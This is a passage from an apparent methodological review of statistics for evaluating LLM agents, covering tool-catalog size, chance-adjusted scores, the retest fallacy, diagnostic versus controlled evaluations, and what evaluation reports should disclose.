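An evaluator can't always shrink a catalog by deleting tools at random. The tasks in *ToolSearcher* needed 1,125 different tools, so a catalog of 1,000 would have made some tasks impossible. Keeping all the needed tools avoids this, but those tools then make up a larger share of the catalog, which may make them easier to find.

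### Adjusting the score for chance

The simplest adjustment for guessing assumes that an agent either knows the answer or picks at random. With n options, it is

adjusted score = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

For five tools in Mem2ActBench, adjusting for guessing gives a score of 92% with random distractors and 62% with similar ones. The adjustment can't remove this gap because a random guess has a 20% chance of success in both cases. With two similar tools, the adjusted score is 56%, so it rises when the list grows to five, even though the agent makes more mistakes. Agents that confuse similar tools aren't guessing at random, so the formula doesn't describe them well.

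Search systems that choose which tools to show an agent need a different baseline. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure called Bits-over-Random:

BoR = log₂(observed success rate / success rate of random selection).

Success here means that at least one suitable item is on the list. If R of N items are suitable and the system shows K, random selection succeeds with probability

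1 − C(N − R, K)/C(N, K),

which is K/N when only one item is suitable. Each bit means that the system succeeds twice as often relative to chance.

BoR is useful when a high success rate is easy to get. In one test, two search systems each retrieved 100 documents per query from a collection of 11,314, of which about 572 counted as suitable. Both systems succeeded every time, but random selection would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Their success rate therefore gave almost no information about how well they searched, and their BoR was only 0.01 bits.

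BoR can also favor lists that are too short. Doubling the length of a list roughly doubles the chance of random success, so BoR falls unless the observed success rate also doubles, which is impossible once that rate is above 50%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 370 tools and 120 test queries. A list of only the top tool included the right one 65% of the time, and a list of five included it 84.2% of the time. BoR is higher for one tool (7.9 bits) than for five (6.0 bits), even though the shorter list left out the right tool about twice as often.

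They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose from the lists. One method varied the length of the list from query to query.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Right tool chosen overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The list of one tool did worst overall. It looks best in the third column because Claude had to choose one tool and could not choose wrongly when the only tool listed was the right one. The other two methods differed by only two queries out of 120.

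The paper concludes that shorter lists also improve the model's ability to choose. The gap between 93.1% and 87.1% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two percentages come from different sets of queries. The five-tool list included the right tool on all 23 queries where the search system ranked it second to fifth, while the adaptive list included it on only about 14 of them. These 23 queries are harder, so including all of them lowers the five-tool list's average. On the 78 queries where the right tool was ranked first, the two methods differed by only about one query.

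BoR also can't measure how well the agent chooses from the list it receives. A BoR of zero means only that nobody shortened the list. Repantis, Singh and colleagues discuss an agent that sees all 58 of its tools, so the right tool is always on the list and BoR is zero. They link this to agents' mistakes in choosing tools, but in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 saw all 100 tools at every step and still had a success rate of 1.00 on 102 synthetic office tasks.

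### When a short list is the right test

A test with a short list of tools is fair if the agent will also receive a short list in use. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) explains that many deployed systems have two stages because catalogs are often too large for a model to read. A retriever picks a few tools, and the model chooses one of them. In the cloud system described above, the retriever passes the model 15 tools, so a test with those 15 is more realistic than one with the whole catalog.

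The evaluator has to use the lists that the retriever produces, including those without the right tool. A retriever picks tools that match the request, so its lists contain many similar tools, and a list of 15 random ones would be much easier to choose from. Shortening the list can also lower the score. Suresh Babu and Iyer tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Amazon Nova 2 Lite, on their 100-tool benchmark. The models completed 83% of the tasks when they saw every tool, 72% with the ten best keyword matches and 61% with the best five. An evaluator who added the right tool to every list would have missed the failures that occurred because the retriever left it out.

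Adding the right tool to the list makes sense for the diagnostic purpose of separating the model's choice from the retriever's search. Yeon and colleagues did this in tests where they added misleading tools to the catalog. Many failures remained even when a suitable tool was always on the list, so a better retriever alone would not have fixed the problem. Shen and colleagues went further in their main results and gave the agent the correct tool, to test whether the agent could fill in the details from memory.

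If every list includes the right tool, the model's score applies only to cases where that tool is available. To predict how the whole system will perform, an evaluator might multiply this score by the share of lists on which the retriever includes the right tool. This works only if the score comes from those same lists. If the evaluator adds the right tool to lists that lack it, the score also covers tasks on which the retriever failed, and those may be harder or easier for the model than the rest.

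Suresh Babu and Iyer's own filter shortens the list to the one tool it identifies as needed next, which raised success to 99%. The filter relies on the current state of the task and a description of what each tool requires and produces, both of which the benchmark supplies. The result is good evidence that the filter works under these conditions, but it doesn't measure the models' ability to choose a tool, because they are shown only one.

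### The best of the agents compared

The pool of agents in a comparison can also be too small. An agent that comes first among five may still be worse than many agents outside the comparison. Exact scores would not fix this, though they would remove the luck that inflates the score of the best of many configurations.

The same reasoning applies to sampled rivals as to sampled items. Suppose there are 100 agents and an evaluator compares the 20th best with four others chosen at random. The 20th best comes first if all four are among the 80 agents below it, which happens about 42% of the time. Researchers rarely choose rivals at random, though, and a new agent can come first much more easily if they compare it with old or weak ones.

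Suresh Babu and Iyer's results show that the best method depends on which methods are compared. The better of their two keyword methods showed ten tools, but showing all 100 worked better still, and their own filter beat both. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues report a similar case in a test with a stronger search system. Two learned methods included the right tool on about 85% and 86% of their lists, while always showing five tools included it on 97.5%. Comparing only the two learned methods would have missed the option that included the right tool most often, though that option used longer lists.

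If each agent runs the tasks separately, its score stays the same when another agent joins the comparison. Measures that depend on the rivals, such as an average win rate, can change. Suppose agent A beats agent C 90% of the time and agent B beats C 70% of the time. If C is the only rival, A has the higher win rate. Now add agent D, which A beats 30% of the time and B beats 60%. A's average win rate falls to 60% and B's to 65%, so B moves ahead although neither agent has changed.

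## How diagnostic tests differ from full controlled evaluations

A developer whose agent keeps failing needs a diagnostic test to find where it goes wrong, because a score of 60% doesn't show this. A buyer choosing between two agents needs a full controlled evaluation. Both can use the same benchmark and number of runs, but they support different conclusions.

| | Diagnostic test | Full controlled evaluation |
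| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find failures and their causes | Estimate a rate, a difference or a ranking |
| Choice of tasks | Tasks likely to expose a failure | The whole task set |
| Conditions | The evaluator can change them to follow a lead | The same for every agent |
| Analysis plan | Can develop as results come in | Fixed before the runs |
| Permitted conclusion | This failure exists, it arises at this step, and this is what to test next | The agent succeeds this often on such tasks, or more often than its rival |

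### Finding the step that failed

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 69 cases in which an agent reconstructs a cyberattack from computer logs. The agent searches the logs and submits an ordered list of the attacker's steps, citing the log entries that support each one. An automatic grader compares the list with the correct steps, which total 849 across all cases. For each step the agent gets wrong, the grader records the first failure: the agent never saw the evidence, saw it but didn't cite it, cited only part of it, or put the step in the wrong order. The best of six model configurations got 39.6% of the steps right.

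The breakdown is more useful to a developer than the 39.6% figure. Llama 4 Scout saw 72% of the relevant evidence but cited only 34% of it in its steps, so its main problem was failing to use what it had found. GLM-5.2 saw slightly less, 67%, but cited 60%.

However, the breakdown of failures by stage doesn't show which models are better at each stage. Larger models failed most often at ordering, but a step can fail there only if the agent has already found and cited its evidence, which larger models did more often. On the longest attacks, GPT-5.5 put 90% to 97% of comparable pairs of steps in the right order, depending on how much irrelevant material the logs contained, compared with 48% to 73% for Qwen3-32B.

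The data also don't show why long attacks had more ordering failures. Of the 36 short cases, 33 came from one collection of Linux logs, but none of the 15 long cases did. The difference could be due to attack length or the kind of log, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that length caused it. Separating the two would require short and long attacks from the same source.

### Twelve chosen cases and a single question

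Liu and colleagues also checked their grader by hand. They picked 12 scored cases to cover all three log sources, every level of noise and length, and eight patterns of success and failure. Reviewers made five judgments on each case, and all 60 judgments matched the grader's.

Choosing the 12 cases to cover the eight patterns was a sensible way to look for faults, since a random 12 could easily have missed some of them. But because the cases were not a random sample, the 60 agreements out of 60 do not estimate the grader's accuracy across the study's 414 results, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that they do. Even with a random sample of 12, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of cases containing a grading error would extend up to 26%. The reviewers could also see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

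A subgroup can even be a single question. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run a simulator to answer 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, drawn from 21 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, three models scored 100% and two scored 0%. That scenario has only one question, so any disagreement between models would produce a 100-point spread, and Zhang and colleagues exclude it when they classify scenarios by difficulty.

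The next largest spread was 80 points, on a scenario with ten questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.2 scored 20%. This is better evidence of a real difference, but it is still one of the most extreme results among 20 scenarios, so it probably overstates the gap. It is a good reason for a benchmark designer to write more questions about that scenario and retest the models.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

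In a controlled comparison, any difference in conditions besides the one under study could explain the result. An evaluator comparing two models therefore has to hold the following equal:

- **Tasks.** Both agents face the same tasks, in the same versions.
- **Scaffold.** Both models run in the same scaffold. If the evaluator is comparing scaffolds, she keeps the model the same instead.
- **Budget.** This includes steps, time, tokens and reasoning effort. On 50 of the chemistry questions, GPT-5.4 scored 72% in the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built and 86% in OpenAI's Codex. Their scaffold stopped after 24 steps, while Codex had only a ten-minute limit. They also set Codex to medium reasoning effort but left the setting unspecified in their own scaffold, so they don't attribute the gap to the scaffold alone.
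- **Tools.** Both agents have the same tools, and the tools return results in the same form. GPT-5.1 scored 63.5% when the simulator returned its output directly (cut at 100,000 characters) and 54% when it returned a table of contents for the agent to look things up in.
- **Grading.** Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, changed a customer-service agent so that it always transferred customers to a human. Its pass rate fell by 22 points when a language model judged the conversations, but by only 7 when a program checked the final state of the bookings. Some tasks require no change to a booking, so an agent that does nothing can pass the program's check.
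- **Failed runs.** The evaluator decides beforehand whether a crash, a timeout or a missing answer counts as a failure, and applies the same rule to every agent.

How evaluators score failed runs can reverse a result. With the table of contents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a valid answer to only 50 of the 200 questions, often because it ran out of steps, and 47 of those answers were right. With direct output, it gave 102 valid answers, of which 94 were right. Direct output scores higher, 47% to 23.5%, if missing answers count as failures, but the table of contents scores higher, 94% to 92%, if the evaluator drops them.

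Two agents can be tested under equal conditions even if their software differs. A buyer comparing complete systems can leave each model in its own scaffold, but she needs to use the same tasks, grading and treatment of failures for both, and a budget that matches what she would pay for in use.

### The retest fallacy

Developers often test a fix by rerunning the tasks that the agent failed. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. The developer rewrites the prompt and reruns those 50. Even if the new prompt makes no difference, the agent will now succeed on about 25 of them. The developer could easily conclude that the new prompt fixed half of the failures and raised the score from 50% to 75%.

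The retest fallacy is to credit the change with these recoveries. It is a form of regression to the mean: the failures include tasks on which the agent was unlucky, and bad luck usually doesn't repeat. An agent with success probability p_i on a task fails it and then solves it with probability p_i(1 − p_i), which averages to V_run over all tasks. Dividing by the overall failure rate gives the share of failures that an unchanged agent will recover:

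expected recovery = V_run / (1 − average success rate).

If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, this is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. The hypothetical agent from the opening section, with a score of 60% and a V_run of 0.105, would recover 26% of its failures. An agent would recover none only if it got the same result every time it ran a given task.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 four times on the 200 chemistry questions without changing anything. It answered 42 questions correctly in every run, 40 in none, and the other 118 in some runs but not others. These counts imply that a question the agent got wrong in one run had about a 32% chance of being answered correctly in another. A developer who reran only the failures and added the new successes would see the score rise from 50% to about 66%.

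Two designs remove the error. The table gives the expected results for the 100-task example when the new prompt has no effect.

| Design | Old prompt | New prompt | Apparent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun the 50 failures, keep the 50 successes | 50 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 25 points |
| Rerun all 100 tasks | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | None |
| Rerun the 50 failures with both prompts | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | None |

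When the developer reruns every task, about 25 of the earlier successes fail, which cancels the 25 recoveries. The full rerun also reveals any tasks that the new prompt breaks. If she started looking for a fix because the first score was unusually low, that score would probably have risen on a second run anyway, so she should rerun the old prompt on all the tasks too.

In the last design, the old prompt is the control. Any failed tasks it solves on a rerun are due to chance, so only successes beyond that number are evidence for the new prompt. If the new prompt solves 35 of the 50 failed tasks and the old one solves 25, the estimated improvement on those tasks is 20 points. This design needs fewer runs when the agent fails few tasks, since testing both prompts on ten failures takes only 20 runs. But it can't show whether the new prompt makes the agent fail tasks it used to solve, so it doesn't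 support a claim of general improvement.

### Lucky answers that look like losses

The same error can make a change look harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the simulator. The simulator raised the scores of five models by 15 to 41.5 points over their better result without tools. But each model also got 10 to 32 questions wrong that it had answered correctly when asked for a direct answer without tools. The paper attributes these errors to tool use.

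Many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, and the five models scored only 27% to 42% when they answered directly. If all their correct answers had been guesses, each model should score about the same with the simulator on those questions as on the whole set.

| Model | Right without tools | Of those, still right with the simulator | All 200 questions with the simulator |
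| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 83% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 59% | 54% |

The last two columns are close for every model except GPT-5.4. Some of the losses may still be real, but there is little evidence that the simulator made the models lose knowledge they had. As a control, the evaluator could ask each model the same questions again without tools and count how many correct answers it loses.

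### A pilot with intervals wider than the effect

Yadav's study applied a fixed rule and then a diagnostic search to the same runs. It introduced seven defects, one at a time, into an airline customer-service agent from τ²-bench to see whether test suites could detect them. One defect deleted a policy clause, and another removed the tool for canceling reservations. One suite had 50 handwritten tasks, and the other had 90 scenarios that a language model generated from the agent's policy. GPT-5.6 Luna served as the agent, the simulated customer and the judge.

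Before the runs, Yadav set a rule that a defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the 95% interval excluded zero. By this rule, the generated suite detected one of the seven defects and the handwritten suite detected none. But the handwritten suite's intervals extended about 15 points to each side, so a defect that truly lowered the pass rate by 10 points would have met the rule only about a quarter of the time. Failure to detect a defect is therefore weak evidence that it was harmless.

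Some defects could not have met the rule even without noise. Only three of the handwritten tasks that the original agent passed required the cancellation tool, so removing that tool could lower the score by at most 3/50, or 6 points. The agent failed all three after the change, but its total score rose from 25 to 27 because results on other tasks changed. Yadav recommends calculating this maximum drop in advance, which requires only the original agent's results and a list of the tasks that each part of the agent affects.

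After seeing these results, Yadav looked only at the seven handwritten tasks that involved the missing tool. The pass rate on them had fallen from three in seven to zero, a drop of 43 percentage points. Yadav then ran each task three more times with both versions. The original agent passed 3 of 21 runs, all on one task, and the altered agent passed none, which reduced the estimated drop to 14 points. Removing the tool almost certainly broke the function, since an agent can't cancel a reservation without it, but the size of the effect was much less certain than it seemed from the first seven results.

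Yadav fixed the main rule beforehand and labels the later analyses as post hoc, so a reader can tell which results tested a prediction. The narrower analysis is a good basis for a new study, which could name the affected tasks in advance and run each one several times.

### Scores settle before the failures run out

An evaluator can measure an agent's average score quite precisely without discovering most of the ways the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails in 30% of runs. One kind of failure occurs in 10% of runs, ten kinds occur in 1% each, and a hundred kinds occur in 0.1% each. The chance of seeing a kind of failure with rate f at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

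| Independent runs | Standard error of the score | Kinds of failure seen, of 111 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 74 |

After 100 runs, the score is precise enough for many purposes, but the evaluator has seen only about 15% of the kinds of failure. The kinds she hasn't seen are rare, so they barely affect the score.

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (April 2026) measured this difference with panels of agent judges. Each judge was a language model playing a user with a particular personality and level of expertise. It talked with a chatbot, scored the answers and noted any issues. Each of the 32 judges completed 15 tasks with both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, for a total of 960 sessions.

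Reliability here means how well a panel's average scores distinguish the 15 tasks from one another, not how well they distinguish chatbots. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.29 with one judge, 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with 32. Eight judges therefore reached 82% of the full panel's reliability, but they found only 42% of the distinct issues that the full panel found. The number of issues followed the curve

issues found = 7.8 × N^0.69

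for N judges, so doubling the panel added about 60% more issues. The curve showed no sign of leveling off at 32 judges.

The reliability figures match the standard formula for averaging N judges, 0.29N/(1 + 0.29(N − 1)), which can never exceed 1. The number of issues has no such limit. Neither pattern required personas, since 32 identical judges without personas produced nearly the same curves through repeated conversations alone.

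In Jung and Na's data, about 53% of the issues were high-impact at every panel size. They suggest that small panels find the critical issues first and that larger panels add corner cases, but the high-impact share should then fall as the panel grows. It seems more likely that panels find common issues first, whether or not they are serious. If so, an evaluator who stops once the score has settled would miss serious failures along with trivial ones.

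The issues are the judges' notes, and nobody checked whether each one was a real fault. The number of issues also depends on how similar two notes must be to be treated as the same issue, but it grew more slowly than the panel at every threshold tested. The exact 42% therefore matters less than this pattern, which simple probability also predicts.

### What a small diagnostic test can justify

The best argument for small diagnostic tests is that one verified failure proves an agent can fail that way, whatever the sample size. The failure needs to be verified because some apparent failures are grading errors, as Wu and colleagues found in their safety tasks.

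Targeted tests can also find faults in few trials. Suppose 1% of requests are refunds for purchases split between two cards, and an agent mishandles half of them. Fifty random requests would have a 22% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 97% for five split-payment refund requests.

Two of the studies above give some support for targeting. Jung and Na's eight expert judges asked harder questions than the seven novices and reported issues in 114 categories, compared with the novices' 60. In Yadav's pilot, a suite of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the seven defects, while mixed suites of the same size, with edge cases included, detected one of them, the forced transfers, in 5 of 20 random draws. The second result is weak because the other 15 draws missed that defect and all 20 reused the same conversations.

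A well-designed test case can also suggest why an agent failed. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted misleading tools among an agent's real ones, each meant to expose a particular mistake. When GPT-4.1 had to convert five miles to kilometers, it skipped the ordinary conversion tool and chose an "advanced" one described as more capable. Other planted tools had outdated data or required a password that the agent didn't have. The six hosted models chose tools with inflated claims 22% of the time on average, but chose tools with a requirement they couldn't meet less than 1% of the time. A developer would therefore want to check first how her agent responds to exaggerated descriptions.

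Those percentages do not estimate how often agents choose the wrong tool in ordinary use. Without the planted tools, this error was impossible, so its rate was zero. The rate also changed with the design of the test. When Anand and Chattaraj planted only the types of misleading tool assigned to each task, GPT-4.1 chose a tool with inflated claims on 58% of the tasks assigned one. When they planted all six types on every task, it did so on 29% of all 120 tasks. Some of that difference may come from the different sets of tasks.

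Counts of discovered failures are also a poor way to compare agents unless the evaluator searches equally hard for failures in each. By Jung and Na's figures, a team that tested one chatbot with 32 judges and an identical one with eight would find more than twice as many issues in the first. Even with equal effort, cases chosen because they broke one agent are biased against it, since a rival may have weaknesses that nobody looked for. If a targeted search finds nothing, it shows only that those cases didn't trigger a failure. The upper limits given earlier for zero failures apply only to tasks drawn at random.

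To turn a targeted result into an overall rate, the evaluator needs to know how common the targeted situation is. If the agent fails half of its split-payment refunds and these refunds are 1% of requests, the failures add half a percentage point to its overall failure rate. The evaluator has to get the 1% from usage records or a random sample of requests, because a set of cases chosen for difficulty doesn't show how often they occur.

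## Reporting that keeps claims within the evidence

The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. One verified run is enough to show that an agent can delete the wrong file, but showing that it rarely does takes hundreds of tasks. An evaluator who has run 50 tasks once each can usually report something useful if she limits her claim to what 50 runs can support.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What evaluators often offer instead |
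| --- | --- | --- |
| This failure can occur | One run in which it happened, confirmed by reading the log | A failing mark from an automatic grader that nobody checked |
| Agent A scores about 60% on this task set | All the tasks, or a random sample of them with an interval | The raw score on tasks chosen for their difficulty |
| Agent A will score about 60% on new tasks | Many different tasks from the same source, with an interval based on tasks, not runs | Many runs of a few tasks |
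| A beats B | Both agents on the same tasks under the same conditions, with a paired interval that excludes zero | Two scores from separate leaderboards |
| This model is better | A paired lead that holds across several scaffolds | A lead in one scaffold |
| This behavior is rare (below 1%) | 368 independent, representative tasks without a failure | Twenty clean runs |

These are minimums. A paired interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence if the evaluator made ten comparisons and reports only the best one. The 368 tasks in the last row are enough only if the agent passes all of them. If it fails once, she needs 555 tasks to keep the upper limit below 1%.

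### Scenarios, cases, runs and attempts

A sample size of 750 can mean 750 unrelated tasks, 75 tasks run ten times each, or 30 variants of each of 25 templates. The standard error differs between these cases, so researchers have to state what they counted. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its units unusually clearly. Its agents audit hospital records, for example to check whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two verdicts for cases the record can't settle.

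| Term | Meaning | Number in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | A reusable audit question with rules for answering it | 25 |
| Case | One scenario applied to one patient's record | 750 (30 per scenario) |
| Run | One execution of a system on one case | 750 per system in the main results |
| Attempt | The number of the repeat, when a system runs a case more than once | One in the main results, three in a smaller study of consistency |
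| System | The model with its scaffold, prompts and tools | 16 |

Many other papers use "scenario" for a single task, which Chatrath's team would call a case.

With these numbers, a reader can calculate the standard error for the claim she cares about. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the highest accuracy, at 76.1%. If the 750 cases were independent, the standard error of that figure would be 1.6 points. But the systems' average accuracy ranged from 37.1% on the hardest scenario to 91.7% on the easiest, so results from the same scenario are correlated. That range suggests that scenarios account for roughly a tenth of the variance. With 30 cases per scenario, the design effect is then 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the standard error for accuracy on new scenarios is about 3.1 points.

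Readers can use the same numbers to judge how stable the ranking is. When Chatrath and colleagues compared pairs of systems on single scenarios, 30.2% of the comparisons reversed the overall order. They conclude that the leaderboard is little help in deciding which system to trust on a particular clinical question. But each scenario has only 30 cases. If two systems typically disagree on a quarter of the cases, chance would reverse roughly a quarter of the comparisons even if the true gap between the systems were the same in every scenario. Most of the reversals may therefore be noise. The conclusion is still sound, because 30 cases are too few to identify the best system for a scenario.

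### What a report needs to contain

A reader needs eight pieces of information to check a claim from a reduced evaluation.

| What to report | Error it exposes |
| --- | --- |
| How the evaluator chose the tasks, and from how many | A convenient or unusually hard subset that passes for a random sample |
| Runs per task | 200 runs of 20 tasks counted as 200 tasks |
| Scaffold, model version, settings and grader | An advantage of the scaffold credited to the model |
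| Size and source of the candidate set | A high score that comes from a short list of easy options |
| Failed and dropped runs | A score that rises because crashes don't count |
| Intervals and how the evaluator calculated them | Noise that looks like a difference |
| Number of configurations tried | The luck of the best of many |
| Results for each task | Faulty tasks, related tasks and mistakes in the analysis |

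A paper can treat failed runs differently for different measures. Chatrath's team counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong when calculating accuracy. Some other measures, such as whether the agent took a forbidden shortcut, require a final report, so the team calculates them only for runs that produced one and says that it does so. In the smaller study, the team reran cases that failed because of the test environment. Rerunning is fair when the agent didn't cause the failure, but rerunning crashes that the agent did cause would give it extra chances.

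Evaluators also drop whole tasks, sometimes for good reason. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* introduces ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from a simulated data service with deliberate faults. One task required an agent to submit 750 records at once, which exceeded its output limit. The paper excludes this task from the main results, explains why, and still reports its scores.

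Reports need to describe model settings with the same care. ComtradeBench requested temperature 0 from every model, but GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 don't accept that setting and ran at their providers' defaults. The paper discloses this and gives the months when the results were collected.

If a language model grades the runs, the report should name it. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 helped produce the reference verdicts, was one of the agents tested, and graded parts of the results. Chatrath and colleagues disclose all three roles. They also note that GPT-5.5 placed fourth among the five OpenAI systems when it graded whether the cited evidence supports each claim, which is some evidence that it didn't favor itself. But those five systems took the top five places on that measure, so a bias toward OpenAI's models remains possible.

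Per-task results let other researchers find problems that the evaluator missed. Srinivasan and Menzies needed them for their paired tests, and Qiu needed them to measure how related tasks widen the error. Ndzomga left out two of HAL's nine benchmarks because they didn't provide clear pass-or-fail results for each task. The most useful format is one file with a row for every run. Each row should list the task, its source or template, the system, the attempt, the outcome, the cost and the reason for any failure.

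### What this costs

None of the eight items requires another run, though evaluators often object that they can't afford better statistics. Evaluators already know how they chose the tasks and how many prompts they tried, and they can calculate intervals from the results they have.

Measuring run-to-run variation costs money, but an evaluator can repeat just a random subset of tasks. At HAL's median price of $3.26 per task, repeating 20 of its 50 SWE-bench tasks would add about $65 to a $163 evaluation. The resulting variance estimate is rough, such as 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.045, but it can distinguish an agent that nearly always repeats its results from a very erratic one.

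Privacy is a better objection to publishing everything. CliniCARE-Bench uses real patients' records, so it plans to release its scenarios and code openly but restrict the patient data to approved researchers. A published file of outcomes can identify each task by a code, which keeps private records and test questions out of public view.

### When the evaluator departs from her plan

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis before the runs begin, usually in a dated public file. It lets readers distinguish a prediction from a pattern that the evaluator noticed afterward. Such exploratory results can still be true and important, but they need a test on new data, because an evaluator can find some pattern in almost any set of results.

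*The Double Measurement Confound* is a useful example because its experiment didn't go to plan. The researchers froze their plan on June 17, 2026. They predicted that faults which become more frequent as an agent makes progress would harm it more than steady faults with the same average frequency. The plan required the model to handle every step itself, named ComtradeBench's original grader as the measure, and said that any departure would make a result exploratory.

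The first experiment departed from the plan on both points. The scaffold carried out most of the task, and the score was the share of records the agent fetched. The experiment found no effect in any of three models. The paper discloses the departure and explains why the result provides little evidence. The new measure did not account for duplicate records, one of the main harms the faults could cause. A model could have changed its score only by choosing to skip a failed page, and none did in 120 attempts.

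The disclosure is good, but a results table and the list of limitations still describe this experiment as preregistered, although the plan's rule makes it exploratory. Someone who reads only the table would be misled, so the exploratory label should appear everywhere the number is reported.

The researchers ran the experiment as planned, and GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower on a 0-to-1 scale when the faults escalated (p = 0.034). The plan required an effect in at least one frontier reasoning model, so the paper reports the prediction as confirmed. It also reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers graded the same runs by comparing the submitted records with the correct ones. The original grader had been rewarding something other than correct data. The evidence is even weaker because the team tested three models, and a p-value of 0.034 is not significant after a Holm correction for three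 tests.

A follow-up experiment, which the paper labels exploratory, limited the number of requests an agent could make. With this limit, the escalating faults harmed all three models, and the effect remained statistically significant after correction for two of them. But a simple program that always retried, with no language model, had a larger loss than any of the three. The limit therefore explains the loss, and the models' decisions could only reduce it.

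### Where the proposals disagree

Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting agent evaluations, but disagree about what to include beside the average score. Mustahsan and colleagues propose an evaluation card with the accuracy, the intraclass correlation and the variance between runs of the same question. They write that many agent benchmarks report one run per agent without intervals, though they don't count how many. In their example, two agents both score 73% but have intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30, which correspond to run-to-run variances of about 0.07 and 0.14. The variance is more useful because the correlation also depends on the mix of tasks.

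*The Double Measurement Confound* favors measures of an agent's worst results. On ComtradeBench, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal averages over 50 runs each, 0.930 and 0.924. In the worst fifth of their runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.720 and Haiku 0.799, which suggests that Haiku is more dependable. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. Which model looks more reliable depends on whether the user cares more about avoiding very bad results or getting good ones. The paper also reports each model's single worst run. That result tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the report also gives the number of runs.

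Ndzomga would report only rankings, not absolute scores, from routine reduced evaluations. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the average Kendall's τ fell to 0.80 when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, which means about one pair of agents in ten was in the wrong order. A ranking alone doesn't show which pairs are in doubt. A better report would also include the subset scores, labeled as such, and group agents that the test can't separate. Because Ndzomga's method still needs occasional full runs, the report should also give the date of the last one.

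Another disagreement is about what the score describes. *The Double Measurement Confound* proposes a "validity card" that states the strongest claim a benchmark can support. A claim about the model is allowed only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test and the grader can tell correct work from bad work. ComtradeBench originally failed both conditions because its scaffold made all the important decisions and its grader gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. The card also records which checks nobody has made, and these don't count as passes.

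Chatrath and colleagues instead rank complete systems and mostly run each model in its provider's scaffold. Either approach is reasonable as long as the evaluator states in the headline what was ranked.

Publishing the results of every run would make some of these disagreements less important, because readers could calculate whichever measure they prefer. It wouldn't settle the last disagreement, because a claim about models still needs runs in more than one scaffold.

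### Official guidance

NIST's statistical guidance, by Keller and colleagues, is the most directly relevant official document. *New Report*, a February 2026 NIST summary, recommends that evaluators state whether a score describes performance on the fixed benchmark or on new questions like those in it, and that they disclose the assumptions behind the estimate.

The guidance also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. These can give narrower intervals but need more assumptions, so evaluators have to disclose that they used them. They can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but their answers to a given question were more consistent on one set than on the other. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 language models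 and three question-and-answer benchmarks. Agent evaluations often have far fewer tasks, which makes the assumptions matter more.

A second document, the NIST draft AI 800-2, covers the evaluation process more broadly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on the draft by March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. In the comment, the researchers also submitted their own findings on agent reliability, which they considered directly relevant to the draft.

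NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope. It notes that many of its practices still apply to agents, but that reliability, scaffold design and the setup of the test environment raise further problems. It refers readers to AI 800-2, METR's example protocol for agent evaluations and work by Rabanser and colleagues for those problems, so evaluators who follow this advice have to assemble their own checklist from several documents.

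### What 148 cases could support

One part of the CliniCARE-Bench study limits one claim carefully but overstates another. Chatrath and colleagues used a 148-case subset for repeated runs and for comparisons between settings. The subset has a higher share of cases that the record can't settle, so they don't compare its scores with the main results. They also decline to rank the 16 systems on it. Only 11 of the 120 pairs of systems differed with p below 0.05, when chance alone could produce about six, and none of the differences remained significant after a Holm correction.

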